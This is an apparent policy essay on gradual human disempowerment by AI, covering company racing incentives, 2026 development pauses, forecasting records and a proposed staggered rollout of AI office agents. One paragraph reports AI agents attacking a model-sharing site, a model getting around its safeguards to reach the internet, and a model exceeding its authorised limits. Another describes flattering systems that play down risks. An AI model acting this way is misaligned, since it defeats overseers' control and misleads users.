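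Luis Martínez tested this more closely in Colombian towns. When towns collected more property tax, their schools, health care and water supply improved. Extra oil royalties improved them much less. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. The evidence suggests that money that doesn't come from their citizens makes governments somewhat less responsive, mostly where people already had little control over them. Norway is only partly reassuring, because its government still needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

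People can be needed and still be treated badly. Plantation owners needed enslaved people's labour and treated them brutally. The Gulf states depend on millions of foreign workers and give them few rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's research on the origins of public schools as evidence that states invest in people they depend on, but Paglayan found that governments often expanded schooling after civil conflicts to teach obedience. People gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse to cooperate, so the right to strike may matter as much as having a job.

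### Two kinds of race

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that do not. AI developers are a useful test of this because they openly say they are racing. Whether companies can stay cautious depends on what one gains by being the only one to go fast. These tables list the company's payoff first and its rival's second.

**When speed pays whatever the rival does**

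| | Rival is cautious | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**When caution pays if the rival is cautious**

| | Rival is cautious | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Company goes fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the upper table, going fast always earns a company 1 more than being cautious, so it faces the same dilemma as the firms on the lake. In the lower table, each company does best by copying the other, so it needs reassurance that its rival will be cautious more than it needs a penalty. If the rival is cautious with probability *p*, caution earns 4*p* on average and speed earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so caution is better when *p* is more than half.

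A company is harder to reassure when it has more rivals. Suppose it has five, and caution is worthwhile only if all five are cautious too. If each is independently 80% likely to be cautious, the chance that all five are is only 33%, so the company should go fast. It would need to be about 87% sure of each rival to raise that chance to 50%, the point at which caution becomes the better choice in this example.

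Companies also compete repeatedly. Even with the payoffs in the upper table, caution can survive if each company expects that sprinting would make its rival go fast in every later round. A company that sprints gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so sprinting is not worthwhile if there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. The petrol stations kept their prices high in the same way. This deterrent fails if a single round decides the race for good, for example because the first company to automate AI research leaves everyone else behind, or if a company can sprint in secret.

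Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race with one winner, in which each team can skimp on safety to get ahead. They found that adding teams can increase the danger. Better information about each other's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks.

### What the AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This change is a sensible response to fast rivals under either set of payoffs, so it does not show which set the company faces.

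Pressure to slow down grew over the summer, when employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democracies and cooperation with China. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. With the payoffs in the lower table, one would expect a company to copy a cautious rival. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than months of delay, and according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

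OpenAI made bigger sacrifices. It halted some training for two weeks in the summer, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because one had got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved a model due for public release in October, after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A leading company can therefore pause when its rivals do not. But these decisions followed accidents or failed tests, and another accident might have harmed OpenAI more than the delay did.

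On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is the best evidence so far that a company can slow down by choice. However, the delay sets Anthropic back by less than its full length, because smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, although a broker also recommended them and they joined a major index.

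Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models. Amodei describes this as a small first step.

OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. As a start, it published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate the figure differently, which makes comparison hard. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a good comparison might even encourage a company slightly behind to take more risks. Competition law might also treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

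A government could remove that obstacle, but President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. The White House has since agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and persuaded leading companies to sign a voluntary accord on safety checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for binding limits on the pace of development but still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

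For the two leading companies, the payoffs in the lower table fit 2026 somewhat better than those in the upper one. But by December the announced pauses had been short, and nobody knew whether they would continue if a rival pulled ahead. The pauses are also evidence about only part of the claim about competition, because a developer that delays training its next model by six weeks has not shown that an insurer or a ministry can keep people in charge under competitive pressure. At the software company that set out to double its output, people stayed in charge of reviewing code but increasingly approved changes without comment.

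### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but is "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He notes that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, with or without AI, yet the rest of society hardly ever unites to exploit that person. He expects many AI systems with many owners to keep each other in check, and sees no reason for Chinese and American systems to collude.

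His point about collusion misses the argument, which does not depend on collusion. Rivalry between China and the United States would give both a reason to hand more decisions to AI. His point about individuals is harder to answer. Most societies protect young children, who cannot work or vote, but children have parents who can do both. If almost everyone became dependent at once, they would have to rely on the goodwill of the few people who had not.

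*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, makes a nearly opposite objection. It accepts Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people would lose influence but doubts that institutions serve people well even now. Its evidence includes a study of 1,779 policy questions by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who concluded that when most Americans disagree with economic elites, they generally lose. Alexander Branham and colleagues disputed that finding after reanalyzing the same data. They found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. If the post is right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, but they are also less able to notice the loss and respond.

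*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote and regulate. They will probably keep it formally, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and that strikes and protests will stop working because the state will no longer need the people taking part.

### Would honest advisers stop it?

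The strongest argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people could prevent a gradual loss of control if AI did what they wanted. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments that matter most. Truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. Because the loss would be gradual, they would also have time to act. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Others are far more worried. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of extinction after people gradually cede control at 50%. Neither figure comes from a calculation that anyone can check.

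*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people will lose control even if AI obeys them, because they will voluntarily give it more and more power. Warnings alone might not stop them, just as warnings would not stop the ten managers at the lake. Advisers could do more by helping rivals negotiate and check on each other, which the critical post also predicts they will do.

People may not want honest advisers either, a possibility raised in the same post as part of an attempt at the best case against its own argument. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that adapt their models for customers. Many customers choose systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so sellers invest less in truthfulness. Customers who want truthful systems can still buy them, but they become a shrinking minority.

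*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users rated conversations more highly when the potential for these effects was greater. The study does not treat relying on AI as harmful in itself, and because it covers only individual chats, it cannot show whether people are losing influence over institutions.

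Some people would deliberately hand control to AI. The critical post argues that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than selfish and incompetent humans. Lotz describes reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, though Amodei disputes that reporting and rejects the idea. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman told an interviewer that companies must guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control. If people chose a handover knowing what it meant, the loss of influence would be intended, although those who had no say could still object.

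### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether AI will replace people so widely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

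Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about competition. They point out that races to cut corners on safety were common in American meatpacking, mining and aviation, and that regulation largely ended them by making companies bear the cost of accidents. In self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and has done better than Uber, which sold its self-driving unit after a fatal crash. But they leave out military AI, where no regulator has authority over the competitors.

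The human bottlenecks in the GitHub study support their view that change will be slow. However, some research now needs less human help. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 improved designs for quantum circuits using an automated evaluator, with no human input between rounds. This worked because software could score each design, which is harder with a law or a marriage.

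Slow adoption would give people time to respond, but it would not refute an argument about gradual change. The argument would be much weaker if people remained necessary as supervisors, but a company has a strong reason to find a way to do without reviewers who slow down its software.

### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments cut services or rights as AI revenue replaces taxes on wages | Services and rights last where few people work |
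| AI weakens that need | Labour's share of income falls far below 60% and stays there | AI does most current tasks, but people move into new jobs and the share holds |
| Competition penalises keeping people involved | Firms that require human approval lose customers to those that drop it | Cautious firms keep their customers and investors for years |
| Losses spread | AI companies use their profits to defeat taxes and labour laws that most voters want | Voters get those laws passed despite the lobbying |
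| People cannot reverse the loss | Organisations try to put people back in charge and fail | Organisations do so at a tolerable cost |

Some obvious statistics would be poor measures of how much influence people are losing to AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who let AI write all their code are not necessarily losing power, since the AI may help them do what they want. Rising wages would not be very reassuring either, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

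What matters most about a loss of influence is whether people can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People often delegate without reaching that point. Shareholders, for example, leave a company to its managers but can still replace them. An organisation that hands decisions to AI could test whether it can take them back by switching the system off for a week and seeing whether its staff can still do the work.

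## Methods for foreseeing and tracking effects on society, and their record

An office can easily switch off its AI system for a week as a test while few staff depend on it, but the test reveals little about what will happen once most of them do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still change a technology early on, when they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the effects, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

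Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), point out that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma often ignore the remedies he proposed. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct easily. A country with many small power stations, for example, can abandon a bad design more easily than one that depends on a few huge ones, though it may pay more for its electricity. He also showed how a forecast can mislead by causing what it predicts. Planners who fear shortages more than surpluses assume that demand will grow fast, and build for it. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more, so the forecast looks correct.

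Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people a say. His advice also requires foresight, since somebody still has to judge which mistakes would be hard to correct.

### Assessing a technology in advance

Technology assessment was an early attempt to supply that judgement. In 1976 Joe Coates defined it as the study of a technology's effects on society, especially those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed", according to the International Association for Impact Assessment. The US Congress had set up its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. OTA's staff and outside contractors gathered evidence, consulted experts and interested groups, and set out options without recommending one. By the time Congress stopped funding it in 1995, OTA had produced about 750 publications, according to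 the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

Nobody seems to have counted how many of OTA's predictions came true. In 1982 OTA expected the volume of paper mail to peak within about ten years because of electronic mail. It was right about the cause, but American mail volume kept rising until 2006. OTA also doubted that Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield would work, and his supporters accused the agency of political bias. Nobody built the full system, so that prediction was never properly tested.

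A thorough OTA report could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes made its decision before the report was finished. Congress also kept tight control of the office. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* describes how OTA mostly answered requests from legislators and was not an independent source of early warnings. Of the criticisms that the Congressional Research Service cites, the most serious for unintended effects is that OTA missed harm that could arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, or when one technology sets off a chain of others.

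Environmental impact statements are easier to check because their predictions concern particular projects, such as how much a mine will pollute a river. In the 1980s Ronald Bisset and colleagues examined 791 predictions for four British projects. They could check only 77, because many predictions were vague or nobody had collected the right data. Of those, 57 were probably accurate. Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements was less encouraging. His score for each prediction was roughly the smaller of the predicted and actual figures divided by the larger. The scores averaged 44%, and only 33% where the damage was worse than predicted. Predicting a whole society's response to a technology is presumably harder than predicting the effects of one mine.

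Forecasters in medicine have rarely checked the accuracy of their predictions. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) found no earlier quantitative evaluation of the systems that warn health services about new technologies. The American research organisation ECRI later reviewed 20 of its own early predictions and judged 15 accurate, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. But ECRI compared them with its updated forecasts rather than with what eventually happened.

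### Ignored warnings and false alarms

*Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in two volumes (2001 and 2013), collects cases in which governments ignored warnings. In 1898, for example, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described how asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Such cases prove that somebody gave a good warning, but because the agency chose cases in which the harm was real, they do not prove that officials could have told that warning apart from bad ones.

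In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to answer this objection by looking for false alarms. They found 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four actually were. These were an expected swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of maize. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not settled whether it was.

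Their count is a good reason to distrust lists of famous false alarms, but it leaves out forgotten warnings, so it does not give the share of all warnings that are false. That share can be high when serious harm is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new technologies will do serious harm, and assessors flag 80% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. They flag 16 harmful technologies and 98 harmless ones, so only 14% of their warnings are right. A 14% chance of serious harm may justify collecting data or delaying a release by a few months, but it seldom justifies a ban.

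### What forecasters get wrong about AI

Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and reported in 2005 that the experts had been less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. He later identified "superforecasters", who do much better on questions about the next year or so.

Even superforecasters have found AI progress difficult to predict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and AI experts how well AI would do on four difficult tests. The institute's 2025 check found that superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely by then and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated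 progress in some climate technologies, so they were not just pessimistic about technology in general.

These questions were about what AI can do, and forecasting its effects on society requires a further step. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. He forecast the technology much better than its effect on the job. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

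People can still prepare despite this record. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024), distinguishes prediction, which identifies the most likely future, from foresight, which explores several plausible futures so that people can manage whichever one occurs. He also stresses learning from a new technology's first users.

### Monitoring after release

Medicines regulators already monitor drugs after approving them, because trials miss some harm. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as one patient in 1,000. Among five million users, that would be 5,000 people. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around the world. Doctors, and now patients, report suspected side effects, and the regulator looks for symptoms reported unusually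 often with one drug.

Monitoring medicines after approval finds many safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the United States approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, the regulator later added a prominent warning or issued a safety alert, or the drug was withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

Voluntary reports work best for rare and striking effects. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway among older people with arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen had protected patients. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial against a placebo confirmed the danger. Databases of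 AI incidents have the same weakness. They can record a chatbot that gives somebody lethal advice, but they miss a slow fall in the hiring of beginners because nobody files a report about it.

Detecting gradual effects requires a baseline and a comparison group. The British scientists who reported the ozone hole had readings from before the damage. Researchers could measure Facebook's effect on students' mental health because the company had opened the site to different colleges at different times. A company that releases a product to everyone on the same day leaves researchers without a comparison group.

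Testing the product itself is not enough. Andrews cites a children's hospital in Pittsburgh where more patients died after it installed a computer system for doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical errors. Another children's hospital, in Seattle, installed the same software and found no rise in deaths, probably because its staff had learned from Pittsburgh's experience and prepared differently.

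### Simulated societies

In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals follow simple rules, and researchers watch what happens overall. This seems to offer a way to observe a society before anyone takes risks with a real one. Most of these models, like Schelling's, explain a known pattern, and fewer have made predictions that researchers could check later.

Nasdaq commissioned a simulation before American stock markets switched in 2001 from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents. In the simulation, smaller price steps could widen the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. After the switch, the gap narrowed substantially. The model made other predictions too, but this one concerned the kind of surprising side effect that people hope simulations will reveal.

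Simulations of the whole economy have done better over short periods. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues modelled Austria's households and firms individually, and their forecasts of growth and other measures were about as accurate as those of standard models. In May 2020 Anton Pichler and colleagues used a related simulation that tracks industries rather than individuals. They predicted that the pandemic would cut British output by 21.5% in the second quarter, and the official estimate was 22.1%. Pichler's team had good data on which industries had closed and what each bought from the others. Nobody has comparable data for predicting how AI will affect trust or political power over twenty years.

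Language models can now play the individuals in a simulation, so researchers no longer have to write a rule for every choice. The simulated people can also argue, bargain and spread rumours. Han and colleagues want to use such simulations to study societies in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. They warn that a language model can behave like a person for different reasons, so it might behave unlike a person in a new situation, which is where a forecast would be most useful. They also note that existing models of societies of people and AI usually treat AI agents as independent, although one company may own many of them and coordinate what they do.

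The evidence that language models behave like people is mixed. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a model the transcripts and had it answer a standard survey as each person. The model matched 69% of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, but it overestimated their size.

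James Bisbee and colleagues got worse results when they asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as various Americans. The average answers were close to those in real surveys, but the answers varied less, and the same instructions gave different results a few months later. Yuan Gao and colleagues found that most language models failed to reproduce the spread of choices people make in a simple game about asking for money.

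The models may predict what groups of people usually say more reliably than how individuals act. That is enough for trying out survey questions but not for forecasting a society, because small errors in each simulated person can grow as they all react to one another. Larooij and Törnberg, who simulated a social network, also reviewed other simulations of this kind in 2025 and found that researchers often judged them by whether the behaviour looked believable, which is a weak test.

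### What AI assessments cover

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 evaluating AI at three levels. At the first level, evaluators would test, for example, how often a model gives false medical advice. At the second, they would test whether people who use the model believe the advice and act on it. At the third, they would look for effects on society, such as fewer people getting vaccinated. Weidinger's team surveyed existing evaluations and found that about 86% were at the first level, 9% at the second and 5% at the third.

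Developers still work mostly on the first level. Their system cards for new models focus on whether a model can help people make weapons or attack computers, whether it deceives its users, and how well its safeguards hold up. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework for severe risks tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind left structural risks out of their safety paper but suggested that its technical work could help with these risks indirectly, since a regulator could set a loosely worded rule if developers knew how to train a model to follow it.

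European law requires more, at least on paper. The AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, to include foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 13 kinds of such risk in 86 academic papers, including damage to democracy and the economy and the concentration of power, but does not assess how plausible each is. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires the companies that sign it to assess four risks for their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other systemic risks, but they have far more freedom to decide which ones matter.

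Under the Act, each company assesses its own models, so even a longer list would miss effects that appear only when everyone's models are in use, such as errors the models share.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, discusses jobs and human autonomy. Its evidence includes a Polish study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics began to use AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI may have caused the drop, but no test of the software would find this kind of effect. The report summarises research by others and does not monitor anything itself.

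Developers' records could fill part of this gap. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people give Claude. In 2025, OpenAI and outside economists analysed about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and found that the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year. Such data shows what people use AI for, but not whether a user's employer then hired fewer people, and each company decides what to publish. Most research at the third level has therefore come from outsiders using payrolls, scientific papers and other records kept for different purposes.

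In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Competition between developers or states, a structural risk, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that, without new safeguards, competition would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

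The experts' probabilities are hard to take literally. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. But the risks overlap, and some experts may have been thinking of financial losses and others of deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The ranking is more useful, because it suggests that developers' assessments leave out a risk, competition, that experts consider about as serious as the capabilities developers do test. The experts also thought practical safeguards could reduce this risk. With those in place, they still put five risks above 10%, but competition was not among them.

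### Predicting or adapting

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems exist will get harder, because the cost of building a system with a given ability falls over time and more developers can then build one. They want societies to prepare for harmful uses by avoiding them, defending against them and repairing the damage. Against faked videos of election candidates, for example, a country could ban their publication, help viewers check where a video came from, and arrange for rapid corrections. They see such preparation as an addition to controls on AI systems.

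The best argument against relying on prediction is that forecasters have misjudged both the speed of AI and its effects. Acting on a forecast can also have unintended effects. From 1939, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers had become scarce, took this to confirm that a weapon was possible, and pressed their government harder to act.

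Adaptation can fail in a worse way by coming too late. People build careers and businesses around a technology before they see its harm, and then resist giving it up. Adaptation also depends on governments, courts and newspapers that still work well. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, AI would weaken those institutions just as people came to need them. It therefore makes sense to rely on adaptation where the harm is reversible, and to take precautions on weaker evidence where it is not.

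American biologists and officials combined the two approaches in the 1970s, when researchers learned to move genes between organisms. Leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments in 1974, and in 1976 the federal government issued safety rules that were stricter for riskier work. Aidinoff and Kaiser stress that people other than scientists helped settle the matter. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a citizens' board met twice a week to question researchers and hear them debate. In 1977 the city adopted rules that went beyond the federal ones and required regular inspections. The research went ahead, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The federal government began to relax its own rules in 1978, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared.

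### A programme for AI agents at work

A government could test whether AI agents that do office work are closing off jobs for beginners, or leaving firms unable to work without the agents, by staggering the release of a new generation of them. It could divide the country into 40 regional labour markets and draw lots to choose 20 that get the new agents at once, while the other 20 wait nine months. It should assign whole regions rather than individual firms, because firms in the same town compete for the same workers, so what one firm does affects the others.

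Such a trial could detect a fairly small effect. Suppose that, for unrelated reasons, the change in the junior share of new office hires varies across regions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between two groups of 20 regions then has a standard error of 2 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.63 points. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.8 points, but could easily miss a smaller one.

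The government should decide in advance who must act at which reading, since afterwards everybody will know which threshold suits them. The thresholds here are only illustrative:

| Indicator | Baseline | Reading that requires action | Who must act, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of new office hires | Payroll records for the past three years | 2 points lower in the early regions than in the others | The labour ministry pays part of the cost of training beginners |
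| Agents' decisions that staff approve without opening the file | How often staff approved colleagues' work this way before release | 10 points above the baseline | Employers cut each reviewer's caseload, and labour inspectors check |
| Teams that can still do essential work for a week without the agents | The same test before release | Fewer than 80% of sampled teams pass | Developers wait to supply the remaining regions until the AI regulator agrees |
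| Share of firms in a vital industry that rely on one model | A register of suppliers at release | More than 40% | The industry's regulator rehearses a failure of that model, much as bank regulators run stress tests |

Bank regulators already use a trigger of this kind. International guidance suggests that they start raising the countercyclical capital buffer when credit, as a share of the economy, is 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, and reach the usual maximum at 10 points. They can depart from the guidance but must explain their decisions publicly.

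Developers would have to tell the national statistics office how much each region and industry uses their agents, but not what anyone typed. Approved researchers could then link these figures to payroll records in a secure facility. The EU already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. The statistics office should define beginners by age and experience rather than job title, because employers could change titles to improve the figures.

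Some AI would still reach the waiting regions, because some firms have offices in both groups and workers can use older tools or foreign services. This would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The rule would need to cover every large developer, or a company that waited would lose customers to one that didn't. Half the country would get any benefits nine months late. Nine months is also too short to reveal a shortage of experienced staff, so the statistics office would have to keep tracking hiring long after the comparison had ended.

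A government that cannot pass such a law could start with its own offices, since it decides when each one begins using AI agents and already has the payroll records.
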